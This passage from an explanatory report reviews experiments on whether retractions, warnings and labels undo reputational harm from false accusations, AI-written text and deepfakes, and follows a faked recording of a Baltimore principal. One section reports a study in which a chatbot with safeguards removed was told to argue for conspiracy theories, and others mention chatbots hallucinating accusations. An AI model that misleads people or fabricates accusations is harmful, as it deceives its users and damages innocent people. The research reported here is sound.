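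Participants rated each candidate again straight after the posts. They liked candidates with a refuted accusation less than those whom nobody had accused, with d = 0.56 in the first experiment (437 people) and 0.50 in the second (517). After half an hour of questionnaires, d was 0.27 in both. In the second experiment, 402 people came back two days later, and it was still 0.27. (This d divides the average drop by how much the drop varied from person to person, so it isn't strictly comparable with a d from separate groups.)

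In a pilot study reported in the *Supplemental Information (SI)*, which used an early version of the posts, candidates averaged 62.2 points if nobody had accused them and 52.9 after a refuted accusation. In a later pilot, also in the SI, the gap was 1.9 points after a short delay and 2.0 after two days.

Cohen and colleagues also held mock elections, in which participants chose between every pair of candidates for the same office, making 108 choices in all. If a refuted accusation did no harm, its target should win half of the contests against unaccused candidates. Targets won fewer than half in both experiments (d = 0.26 and 0.23), and again two days later (d = 0.22). In the pilots they won between 46% and 48%. A loss of two to four percentage points could decide a close election, but it is much smaller than the losses exonerees suffered when they wrote to landlords.

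The supplement also makes it possible to estimate e, the share of the accusation's effect that the correction removed. In its statistical models, a refuted accusation had about a quarter of the immediate effect of an unrefuted one, so e was about 0.75. On the later ratings, e was only about 0.6. The harm left after a refutation had shrunk by then, but the effect of unrefuted accusations had shrunk faster. After half an hour, an unrefuted accusation had only about a fifth of its immediate effect, presumably because participants had by then read about 27 people and could no longer tell them all apart. Readers may not lose track in this way when an accusation turns up every time someone searches for the accused person's name.

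### Remembering the correction and still disliking the person

Forgetting the refutation does not fully explain the lasting harm, which also appeared among people who remembered both the accusation and the refutation. Cohen and colleagues ended each experiment with a memory test (two days later in the second) that showed participants four posts about each candidate, two they had seen and two they hadn't. When the researchers looked only at cases in which a participant had classified all four correctly, the harm remained, with d = 0.33 and 0.41 for the immediate ratings and between 0.30 and 0.34 for the later ones. The choice task was less clear. The effect held in the first experiment, but in the second only 49 people remembered enough to be included, and it was no longer significant.

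The harm was greatest in the ratings participants gave straight after the refutation, which a failure of memory does not easily explain. Memory may still have played a part two days later. Recognising a post on the screen is easier than recalling it unprompted, so some participants may have rated a candidate then without recalling the refutation.

Two days later, participants recognised accusations better than the neutral posts matched to them (d = 0.37), while refutations had no such advantage. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the emotion an accusation arouses makes it easier to remember and worsens impressions of the accused, though they didn't measure emotion directly. In the ratings made straight after the posts, refuted accusations did somewhat more harm among younger people, those who said they trusted their intuition, and those who knew less about how social media work. Republicans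 and Democrats didn't differ. None of these traits reliably predicted the harm in the later ratings or choices.

Political scientist Emily Thorson uses the term "belief echoes" for the effects on attitudes that remain after people accept a correction. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative information about politicians continued to shape attitudes after it was discredited, even when the correction came immediately. In one experiment, the false claim was that a candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. Thorson's doctoral dissertation of the same name (Thorson, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of echo. An affective echo is largely unconscious and occurs because the accusation moves people's feelings more than the correction moves them back. A cognitive echo comes from deliberate reasoning, when a reader accepts that the claim was false but concludes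 that other bad things about the candidate are more likely to be true.

The familiar assumption that an accusation must have some basis isn't always foolish, because a human accuser may well have had some reason for suspicion even if the particular charge fails. A hallucinated accusation doesn't come from anyone's suspicion. A correction that explains this might therefore weaken a cognitive echo, but there is less reason to think it would do much to weaken an affective one.

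Psychologists have tried to measure such feelings with implicit measures, which record spontaneous reactions to a face or a name instead of asking for an opinion. Thomas Mann, a psychologist writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes an experiment in which participants read about one group of people massacring another. The experimenters then said that they had mixed up the two groups' names. Participants immediately reversed their stated opinions, but their automatic reactions hardly changed. Wyer's 2010 paper, *You never get a second chance to make a first implicit impression*, reports the same pattern for a single person. Participants were told that a man belonged to a particular social group, then learned that he did not. They corrected their explicit impressions of him, but their implicit impressions still reflected the original belief.

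Even Ecker and Rodricks, who found that participants' explicit impressions recovered completely, saw tentative signs that the retracted slap affected how people rated the student's face. Psychologists disagree about how well automatic reactions predict behavior, so a brief feeling of dislike may not cause anyone to lose a job. But such a feeling is consistent with the unease that exonerees seem to arouse in people who accept their innocence.

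### Why the experiments disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to from their headlines. The table shows how much each accusation lowered liking when it was left uncorrected, and how much of that drop remained after the correction. The two research teams used different units, so only the last column can be compared across them.

| Experiment | Drop without correction | Drop remaining after correction | Share removed (e) |
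|---|---|---|---|
| Mickelberg and colleagues, affair | 0.74 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Same, dog | 1.51 | 0.31 | 79% |
| Same, tree | 0.69 | none | 100% |
| Cohen and colleagues, first experiment, at once | 0.458 | 0.119 | 74% |
| Same, second experiment, at once | 0.503 | 0.122 | 76% |
| Same, second experiment, two days later | 0.115 | 0.045 | 61% |

The retraction removed about four-fifths of the damage from both the affair allegation and the dog allegation, yet the first counts as a full recovery and the second as a case of continued influence. The dog allegation did twice as much damage, so the remaining fifth was large enough to detect. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the true effect may be very small, which would produce this mixture of positive and null results. With 100 people in each group, an experiment would detect a real difference of d = 0.2 only about three times in ten. Cohen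 and colleagues had each participant rate nine candidates of each kind, which makes small differences much easier to detect.

However, sample size can't explain everything. When Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the likeability ratings from their new experiments with the one comparable result from 2024, the estimate was close to zero (−0.07 in standardised units, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.05). So whatever harm remains after a retraction for a stranger like John is probably smaller than the harm to the candidates.

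The difference may arise partly because participants had more than twenty other statements about John to judge him by, whereas readers judged the candidates on a short biography and one scandal. If so, a false accusation should fade more completely among colleagues and neighbours, who know much else about the accused, than among strangers who have just looked up their name. A vivid incident might also resist correction better than a mild one. The result for the kicked dog fits that idea, but the result for the slapped girlfriend doesn't, and Mickelberg and colleagues admit that the two acts look much alike.

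The gap explanation doesn't account well for the different results either. Retracting the claim about the kick left the dog's head injury unexplained, and retracting the claim about the felled tree left the view of the river equally unexplained.

Ecker and Rodricks collected ratings only at the end and found no effect, as did Mickelberg and colleagues in two of three experiments. These results count against the suspicion that repeated ratings had hidden an effect by putting too much weight on the retraction. Cohen and colleagues found their largest effect when participants read the refutation last.

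Politics is a better candidate because many people already expect politicians to be dishonest, so a scandal fits what they think they know. Mickelberg and colleagues report that Thorson's effect appeared only for politicians from the party that the participant opposed. Thorson's dissertation gives a more complicated account, in which affective echoes cross party lines and cognitive echoes depend more on existing views. Cohen and colleagues left party labels out of their materials and still found harm, so hostility to the opposing party can't be necessary, and a general distrust of politicians might be enough.

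The same idea could apply outside politics. Another experiment by Mickelberg's group found that a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression continued to affect readers' judgements of a patient, perhaps because it matched an existing stigma. However, a name with stereotypical associations made no difference to Ecker and Rodricks's result. An accusation against a priest or a banker may plausibly be harder to correct than one against John, but the evidence is thin.

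All these experiments used people whom the participants had never heard of. Misinformation may hardly change attitudes to famous people. Coppock et al. (2023) tested the effects of misinformation circulating during the 2020 American election, and of fact-checks of it. The misinformation raised false beliefs by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale and the fact-checks lowered them by 10.5, but neither did much to change people's feelings about the politicians and organisations concerned. A senator's reputation rests on decades of news coverage, whereas most readers may know nothing about a private citizen except what appears on the screen.

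### What makes a written correction work

Giving people an alternative explanation is the best-supported way to make a retraction more effective. When a retraction replaces one cause of a fire with another, people rely on the first much less, though Hey and colleagues note that some influence often remains. Martin Bernklau, whom AI falsely accused of crimes, could explain that his name appears beside those crimes because he reported on the court cases.

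An explanation of this kind may also change people's automatic reactions. Mann and Melissa Ferguson gave participants a story about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and damaged them. Some then learned that the houses were on fire and that he was looking for children trapped inside. Their automatic reactions to him turned from negative to positive. Others learned instead that he had once jumped in front of a subway train to save a baby, which people in a pilot test had judged just as admirable. Their reactions changed much less, because the subway rescue did not change the meaning of the break-ins as the fire did.

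Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found something similar for considered moral judgements. People usually lower their opinion of someone more readily than they raise it, but this pattern could reverse when new information changed how readers understood the original act, partly because they began to attribute it to circumstances rather than to the person. This suggests that explaining the incident itself helps a falsely accused person more than listing good works and character references.

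Explaining how the mistake happened seems to help less. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) compared corrections that only called a claim false with corrections that also attributed it to deliberate deception or an honest error. In their second experiment, the explanation had no detectable benefit. They studied reasoning about events, so their result doesn't contradict the Canadian lecture on wrongful convictions, which improved students' attitudes towards exonerees. But it is a reason not to expect too much from a paragraph on how chatbots make things up. Cohen and colleagues' refutations all explained where the accusation had come from, and a quarter of the immediate harm still remained.

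The evidence on sources is mixed. Hey and colleagues found that a credible retractor helped, provided readers knew who it was before they read the retraction. *Vaccination against misinformation*, a study of ways to protect readers in advance, found that trustworthy sources did no better than expert ones, and suggests that participants may not have been paying attention to the source. A correction should therefore probably open with the name of the court, newspaper or company that backs it. This takes no extra work, and a name at the bottom may come too late to help.

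The effect of detail is harder to judge, because detailed corrections usually differ from short ones in other ways. In *Debunking*, Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) pooled earlier experiments and found that more detailed corrections tended to work better, but that the original misinformation also tended to persist more when the corrections were detailed. The retractions about John were single sentences with no supporting detail, and they removed at least as much of the damage as the fuller refutations did for the candidates.

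The experiments suggest that a correction can plainly state the accusation it is correcting, at least to people who have already heard it. Researchers once feared that repeating a false claim would make it more familiar and so more believable, but *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) reports that studies have failed to replicate this backfire effect.

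A denial can harm someone's reputation among people who never heard the accusation. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed students newspaper headlines about people they didn't know. Asking in a headline whether someone had links to the Mafia did almost as much damage as asserting it. Headlines denying a wrong also left readers with a worse impression than neutral ones, though the damage was smaller. These readers had no earlier accusation to correct, so they learned of it from the denial. If few people saw a chatbot's false accusation, the victim therefore has good reason to prefer private notification to a public statement, provided someone can identify the recipients.

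## Experiments on AI-made videos and text that people are told are false

Participants read the accusations against John, the student and the invented candidates instead of seeing or hearing them in a recording. Deepfakes also tend to be corrected differently. The retraction about John denied the accusation, whereas a deepfake may get only a label stating that AI made it. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach by requiring people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial.

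The best-controlled experiments on deepfakes test labels that viewers read before they watch. Such a label is strictly a warning, not a correction, because viewers have not yet seen the claim. These experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about whether a correction would help someone whose neighbours watched a fake video a week before learning it was fake.

### A confession in a bar

Earlier studies had compared people who saw a deepfake with a warning to people who saw it without one, but none had included a group that never received the accusation. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) added such a group in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They also made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before.

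In the first two experiments, American participants read a short introduction to John Carter, an invented local government official. They then watched a minute of footage, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, in which he admitted taking a bribe. An actor played Carter in the real version, and the researchers made the deepfake by replacing his face with another actor's. The control group watched the real version with slot machine noise over the incriminating words.

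The specific warning stated that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake", and explained what a deepfake is. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint was labelled "impossible to say", the sensible answer for anyone without evidence. Participants also gave their reasons, so the researchers could count how many thought Carter was guilty because of the video. One participant who was sure of his guilt wrote, "He admitted that he took the money".

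The first experiment compared 75 people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning with 100 in the control group. The warned viewers gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, a large difference (d = 0.96). Of the warned viewers, 53% thought Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 12% of the control group. Only 13% gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say".

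The second experiment had 275 participants. It added groups who saw the deepfake without a warning and tested a general warning that only asked viewers to be aware that deepfakes exist. The third, with 223 people in Britain, used a video in which Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, appeared to confess to her followers that someone had seen her eating a burger. This time AI generated the whole video, after training on three minutes of an actor telling an unrelated story. The table shows the share of viewers in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty because of the video.

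| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Carter, real footage | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Carter, confession obscured (control) | 10.4% | | |
| Palmer, deepfake | 87.5% | | 56.0% |
| Palmer, real footage | 83.3% | | 78.9% |

Without a warning, the Carter deepfake raised this share by 76 percentage points over the control group. The specific warning removed 39 of those points, so e was about 0.52. Using average guilt ratings instead gives a somewhat higher figure of 0.63. With only 34 to 48 people in each of these groups, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. Even so, it looks lower than in John's case, where a one-sentence retraction removed about 80% of the damage.

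Clark and Lewandowsky may have made the warning look weaker than it was by excluding viewers who could not answer a question about where Carter said the money was. The question was a reasonable check on attention, but Carter revealed the location only in the closing seconds, so someone who read the warning and then stopped listening would have been excluded.

### People who knew the video was fake

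Many viewers who accepted that the video was fake were still influenced by it, so disbelief in the warning could explain only some of the remaining influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers concluded that the video was a deepfake. They gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the whole group, and 28 of them thought him guilty because of what he said in the video. In the second experiment, 47 people saw the deepfake after a general or specific warning and accepted that it was fake, but 21 of them still relied on it. In the third, 15 of the 30 people who accepted that it was fake still relied on it.

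Warned viewers in the first experiment also thought Carter less suitable for a public position than the control group did (d = 1.02). This question is as close as any of the deepfake experiments come to measuring how other people would treat the accused, but participants were only giving an opinion about a fictional man and did not have to decide whether to employ him.

Viewers who decided that the video was fake mostly cited something in the video itself. In the third experiment, 24 of these 30 viewers pointed to something such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. A warning may therefore work partly by prompting people to look for flaws, in which case it should work less well on a fake that has none.

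Clark and Lewandowsky also showed people real footage wrongly labelled as a deepfake. The results give some idea of how much less a warning would help against a flawless deepfake, since viewers would be in the same position. On the real Carter video, the specific warning removed only about 30% of the effect. On the real Palmer video, it lowered the share who thought her guilty by only four points, and average guilt ratings did not differ significantly. The data were collected between 2022 and 2024, so today's fakes may be closer to the real footage than to the deepfakes in the table.

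### What a label leaves open

Everything participants knew about Carter came from an invented story, so their answers may have been more reasonable than the figures suggest. People watching a crime film readily call a character guilty while knowing that an actor is speaking lines, and some participants may have answered the question about Carter in the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky call their design a "nested fiction", a fake video within a fictional scenario, and accept that they cannot rule out this explanation. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of such confusion, but the experiments did not test for it directly.

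The experiments also never established that Carter was innocent. A confession known to be fake is no evidence either way about whether he took a bribe, so warned viewers should have ended up where the control group was, close to "impossible to say". On average they didn't. But the label gave them less information than a real correction could. Someone falsely accused can deny the act as well as the recording, show where they were at the time, or perhaps identify the person who made the fake. The retractions about John denied that he had done it, which may partly explain why they removed more of the damage. None of the deepfake experiments compares a label on the recording with a statement that clears the person.

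### A false witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which the deepfake showed an accuser instead of the accused. Each had 1,250 participants in the UK, who first read about a hit-and-run crash that had left a mother with fractured ribs and a head injury. The account quoted a local politician, Christian Whittaker, on the poor state of the road, but didn't identify the driver. The control group saw only this account. Everyone else then watched what looked like a clip from a local podcast, in which a woman said she had seen Whittaker drive away.

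Half of these viewers were first warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false". Unlike Clark and Lewandowsky's label, this warning applied to the claim as well as the video. Warned participants thought the video less reliable and Whittaker less likely to be guilty than unwarned participants did. Yet every group that saw the video, warned or not, thought him more likely to be guilty than the control group did. This result is much firmer than the earlier ones because each group had about 250 people.

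Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the witness less believable. In the first experiment they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research suggested that British listeners would trust the Indian accent less. Participants instead found the Indian-accented version more reliable, and thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty after hearing it. The researchers suspect that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in an accent they know well. If so, viewers were again relying on flaws that better software will remove.

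In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. The introduction affected guilt ratings more than the warning did. Together, the unflattering introduction and the warning reduced the video's effect by about half, compared with when the witness was introduced as a doctor and no warning appeared. The warning had less effect when viewers already had a reason to doubt the witness.

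Spearing and colleagues do not recommend discrediting the witness. The woman whose face and voice appear in a deepfaked accusation never made it, so discrediting her harms a second innocent person. The method makes no sense when a deepfake shows the victim appearing to confess, because it would mean discrediting the victim. Exposing whoever made the fake might work better, but the researchers leave that for future studies.

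The researchers were somewhat surprised that the accusation survived, because retractions had worked well in experiments like the ones about John. They suggest that discounting the witness leaves a gap in the story, which viewers may fill with the only name they have. This can't explain the results about Carter, since the video was the only reason to think there had been a bribe, and discounting it left nothing to explain.

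### Fakes that people disbelieve

Carter and Whittaker had no reputation before the experiments began. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) used well-known politicians instead. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in the study in 2021. They answered questions at the start, two days later and three days after that.

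Each participant watched either a genuine political speech or a manipulated one. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch fake, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigrants. Some participants read general advice on spotting false news before they watched. Others read a fact-check immediately afterwards that refuted the statements point by point, which made it a true correction, unlike the warnings about Carter and Whittaker.

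Participants in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of the two politicians still fell. Supporters' opinions fell the most, partly because opponents' ratings were already too low to drop much. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The general advice had almost no effect. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on how deepfakes affect people, also cites evidence that they can worsen attitudes towards a politician even when viewers don't find them credible.

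By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded anyway. That matters more for the target than the failure of the fact-checks, but it may not hold for a private person, who has no long public record for viewers to fall back on. The study also controlled how often people saw the fake. Americans who saw it twice thought worse of Pelosi than those who saw it once, and a clip that spreads through a community may reach the same people many times.

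In an experiment reported in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), 2,085 participants encountered fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos made participants' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions less favorable to the politician, whether the forger had used AI or simpler editing. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced this damage and in some cases eliminated it.

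The two studies' results may differ because of how many people believed the fakes to begin with. A fact-check can only undo harm that depends on believing the fake. Few viewers seem to have believed that Pelosi supported the rioters, so most of the damage to her must have had another source, such as viewers' discomfort at watching her appear to say it. An ordinary scandal is easier to believe, so a fact-check has more false belief to correct. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, fact-checks should help more against the plausible fakes that a malicious colleague might make than against absurd ones.

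Dan also found that text-only fakes did no substantial harm to the politician's reputation. This finding should somewhat reassure people whom a chatbot has accused in writing, but accusations in written posts did hurt the invented candidates in Cohen and colleagues' study.

### What the label should say

The labels that social media companies attach to AI-made pictures are much less prominent than the warnings in these experiments. Spearing and colleagues showed their warnings by themselves on the screen for at least five seconds. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested a small banner below the image, which is closer to ordinary practice. They showed 7,579 Americans posts containing misleading AI-made images that had already circulated online. Some participants said they had not noticed the label at first.

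All the labels reduced belief in what the posts implied, but only modestly. People who saw a label believed the claim less, by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The effect varied somewhat with the wording. In the first experiment, a label stating that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14, compared with 0.27 for one stating that the image had been manipulated. In the second, a label describing the content as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered it by 0.34.

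The plain "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. In the first experiment, labels that called the image artificial, manipulated or false did reduce sharing. This makes sense because people make AI images for jokes and decoration as well as deception, so knowing that AI made an image doesn't tell viewers whether its message is true. When a fake image accuses someone, a label that mentions only AI leaves out the most important fact, which is that the accusation is false. It may also let the image keep spreading.

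Wittenberg and colleagues compared labelled posts only with unlabelled ones, so their experiments can't show how much of the harm a label leaves behind.

### Corrections of AI-written text

Results for text are more hopeful, although none of the experiments tested an accusation against a private person. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write one-sided articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The second experiment's version included invented professors and statistics, much like the made-up sources in a hallucinated crime report.

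The articles swayed readers about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author, so people accused by a chatbot can't count on readers to discount the claim because of its source. ChatGPT's disclaimer that it "can make mistakes" had no detectable effect when it appeared after the article. When readers first saw a fuller explanation of why AI systems produce falsehoods, they trusted AI less in general, but the explanation did not significantly reduce the article's influence in either experiment. Readers may have become suspicious of AI without knowing which of the article's arguments were wrong.

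In the second experiment, some of the 620 participants read a 77-word correction after the article. The correction stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence (d = 0.36) but did not eliminate it. The answers of people who read both the explanation beforehand and the correction afterwards did not differ significantly from the control group's.

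Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence. This is possible but not certain, because in their own statistical comparison the data were only about twice as likely if no influence remained as if some did. The result is still useful for drafting corrections, because the specific refutation seems to have helped readers apply their general doubts to the article. A company correcting a chatbot's accusation could explain that the model makes things up, and then state exactly which parts of the story it made up.

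*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used stronger corrections. In four studies with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants who had heard arguments for the theory then learned that the chatbot had misled them, and in a second conversation the AI rebutted the false claims from the first.

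In the first study, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Its arguments raised belief in the theory by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The correction then lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level after the correction. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, reached 99% after the first conversation, and finished at 10%.

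By the measure used for Carter, e here is greater than 1. But the false arguments may still have had a lasting effect, even though participants ended below their starting point. In the first study, participants who had only heard arguments against their theory ended 12.1 points lower, about six points below those whom the chatbot had misled and then corrected. The misled group might have moved further without the earlier falsehoods. The comparison is rough, because one kind of conversation was meant to argue against the theory as a whole and the other to correct particular claims.

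These corrections also came within minutes, reached everyone, and responded to the exact claims each person had read, which real corrections rarely do. In practice, only a company that stores its users' conversations could write corrections like these. Costello and colleagues did not question participants again later, so their results can't show whether the false belief returned once people had forgotten the second conversation. Doubts about a theory may also be easier to reverse than dislike of a person, judging by the participants who stopped believing the Pelosi video but still thought less of her.

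In the fourth study, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post against it rose by about 22 percentage points. Chatbots that argued for the theory raised belief in most cases, but increased the share who would post in its favour by at most nine points. Readers may be less willing to repeat a chatbot's false claim than to believe it. However, nobody published these posts, and many people would be more embarrassed to promote a conspiracy theory than to pass on gossip about a neighbour.

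### When people doubt real recordings

A general warning can help someone who appears in a fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, it lowered the average guilt rating for the Carter deepfake from 2.14 to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did (0.62). But it did not make viewers more likely to think the video was fake. It seems to have made them less willing to rely on video in general, because it also lowered the guilt rating for the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

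A specific warning wrongly placed on a real video can also make people doubt it. The share of viewers who accepted the real Carter confession fell from 89.7% to 65.8% when it was wrongly labeled a deepfake. Even an accurate warning can make people doubt other material. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, participants who had read the warning about the false witness also had less trust in the voiceover that introduced her.

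When only some fakes are labelled, viewers may take a video without a label as genuine. Wittenberg and colleagues warn of this "implied authenticity" effect, though studies have produced conflicting results on whether it occurs. If it does, a system that labels most deepfakes could make things worse for the people shown in the deepfakes it misses.

Doubt about recordings also gives guilty people an excuse. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger) tested how well people tell real videos from fakes, and found that participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when they showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a politician gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, using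 real scandals and invented responses from the politicians. False claims of misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but were largely ineffective against video. *A Liar's Dividend* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found only this one series of studies on whether people benefit from claiming that real recordings are deepfakes.

Calling a video fake has only a weak effect on viewers. This is good for public accountability, but it is discouraging for an innocent person in a deepfake. A guilty politician and an innocent person make the same denial, and viewers have no immediate way to tell who is lying. If they mostly ignore the politician's denial, they may also ignore the innocent person's, at least until someone else examines the recording and confirms that it is fake.

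## A school principal and a fake recording

On 17 January 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish families. He told detectives the same day that it was fake. On 25 April, 99 days later, Baltimore County police confirmed that he was right and arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, for making it. Few deepfake victims will get a correction as authoritative or as widely reported, so the case is a useful test of how much a good correction can do.

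### The first day

The recording first circulated on 16 January, when an unknown Gmail user emailed it to three members of staff, including Darien himself, according to Lake's CNN report, *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language*. One teacher admitted passing it to a student who she knew would spread it quickly. She also sent it to news outlets and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

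*Welcome to Fakesville* (Kushner, 2024) reconstructs the next day. A Baltimore Instagram account with about 240,000 followers posted the clip. At 5 p.m. DeRay McKesson, an activist whom Eiswert had once taught, shared it with his 900,000 followers on X and called for Eiswert's dismissal. By 8 p.m. people were threatening to kill Eiswert's family, and a detective had come to the house with officers who would stay to guard them.

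Within hours, one copy of the recording was on its way to two million views, about 60 times the population of Pikesville, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. Most of those viewers presumably lived elsewhere and would never meet the principal. But the recording also reached his employer, staff and students' parents. The school system removed him as principal and put him on paid leave, and angry callers overwhelmed the front desk.

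Some people did try to check the clip. Alfie Malone, a part-time postman and podcaster in Baltimore, compared it with genuine recordings of Eiswert before sharing it, and they sounded the same. This test can't catch a good voice clone, because the software builds the clone from genuine recordings. Malone told the BBC that the clip also felt true because it matched the racism he had experienced at school and at work.

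People who know the accused well evidently don't always give them the benefit of the doubt, although the experiments on retracted allegations gave some reason to hope that such people would be harder to mislead. McKesson had sat in Eiswert's classes, and wrote that he was "in no way surprised". He is only one person, though, and he was reacting before any official correction.

### Ninety-nine days

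The first denial came out almost immediately and made things worse. Kristen Griffith, an education reporter at the Baltimore Banner, asked Eiswert's union representative for comment, who said they believed the clip was AI-generated. When she published this, many readers took it for an excuse.

The union then looked for better evidence. Within 48 hours, it gave the school system an expert analysis that found the recording "at a minimum, substantially altered", according to the lawsuit Eiswert later filed. The lawsuit also claims that Eiswert passed a polygraph test and that Kathy Albert, the assistant principal, told detectives she had not been present for any such remarks, the Baltimore Banner reports. *AI Fraud in Public Life* (2025) cites a television report that the school was under new leadership by 30 January.

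| Date | Days since the clip spread | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | 0 | The clip goes viral and police begin guarding Eiswert's home |
| 19 January 2024 | 2 | By this date, the lawsuit alleges, the school system has the union's analysis |
| 26 March 2024 | 69 | Eiswert makes his own first public statement |
| 25 April 2024 | 99 | Police announce that the clip is fake and arrest Darien |
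| July 2024 | about 180 | Eiswert starts work as principal of another school |
| 28 April 2025 | 467 | Darien enters his plea and a judge sentences him |
| Late October 2025 | about 650 | Eiswert's lawsuit ends in a settlement |

The main dispute in the case is whether the school system should have spoken sooner. Superintendent Myriam Rogers called the remarks "deeply disturbing" and said she could not confirm the recording was genuine. Eiswert's lawyers argue that condemning the remarks implied he had made them. When a reporter asked in April why officials had taken three months to vindicate him, Rogers replied that they had asked everyone not to rush to judgement.

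Rogers had some reason to be cautious. The analysis came from the accused man's union, and if the recording had been real, clearing him would have wronged the students he insulted. But if the lawsuit is right about the dates, she could truthfully have announced in the first week, without clearing him, that experts had found signs of tampering and that the police were checking. In Carmel, New York, where students had faked videos of a middle school principal making violent racist threats, the district told parents plainly that the videos were fake and made with AI.

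The police may also have issued the correction later than they could have. They declared the recording fake on the day they arrested Darien, although it takes less evidence to show that a recording is fake than to show who faked it. It is unclear when they became sure it was fake. Naming a culprit probably made the correction more convincing, but if the police waited until they could name one, Eiswert endured weeks of threats and suspicion as a result.

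Even a correction on the second day would have come too late to prevent the death threats and McKesson's post. But it might have come before the school settled under other administrators, who were still in charge when the police finally cleared the principal.

### The evidence behind the correction

Research on exonerees suggests that the most effective proof of innocence might be a real culprit, and the police could offer one. They could also point to a motive. Eiswert had been investigating a $1,916 payment to Darien's roommate for coaching a girls' soccer team, which the roommate had apparently never done, and had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract. A detective used Google records to trace the Gmail account to an internet address belonging to a relative of Darien's, and its recovery number to Darien himself. Darien had also searched for AI tools on the school's network in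 the weeks before the email.

The forensic evidence was good, but it did not show quite what the headlines implied. *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffith, 2025) reports that prosecutors told the court that Catalin Grigoras, a media forensics expert, had found traces of AI-generated content. But Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* quotes Grigoras's own report as finding "no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools". Grigoras did establish that the clip could not be an original recording, because it had six major breaks and the voice spoke for 44 seconds without taking a breath. Someone could have spliced it together by hand, though that would have needed a lot of source material and time.

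The direct evidence that AI was used came from Darien's phone, which the police could not unlock for nine months. He had searched for voice cloning, paid for a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded a private conversation he had with Eiswert in 2023.

Eiswert's innocence didn't depend on whether AI made the recording, because a hand-spliced one would have been just as false. A correction stating that the person never said the words is therefore safer and quicker than one stating that AI produced them.

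### Those who didn't hear, and those who did

In August 2024, four months after the police announcement, a BBC reporter talked to a woman named Sharon near the school. For several minutes, Sharon spoke as though the recording were real. When her husband reminded her that it was fake, she agreed that she had found out later, but said she was still angry about it. Malone told the BBC that he had spoken that same day to a friend who did not know that AI was involved.

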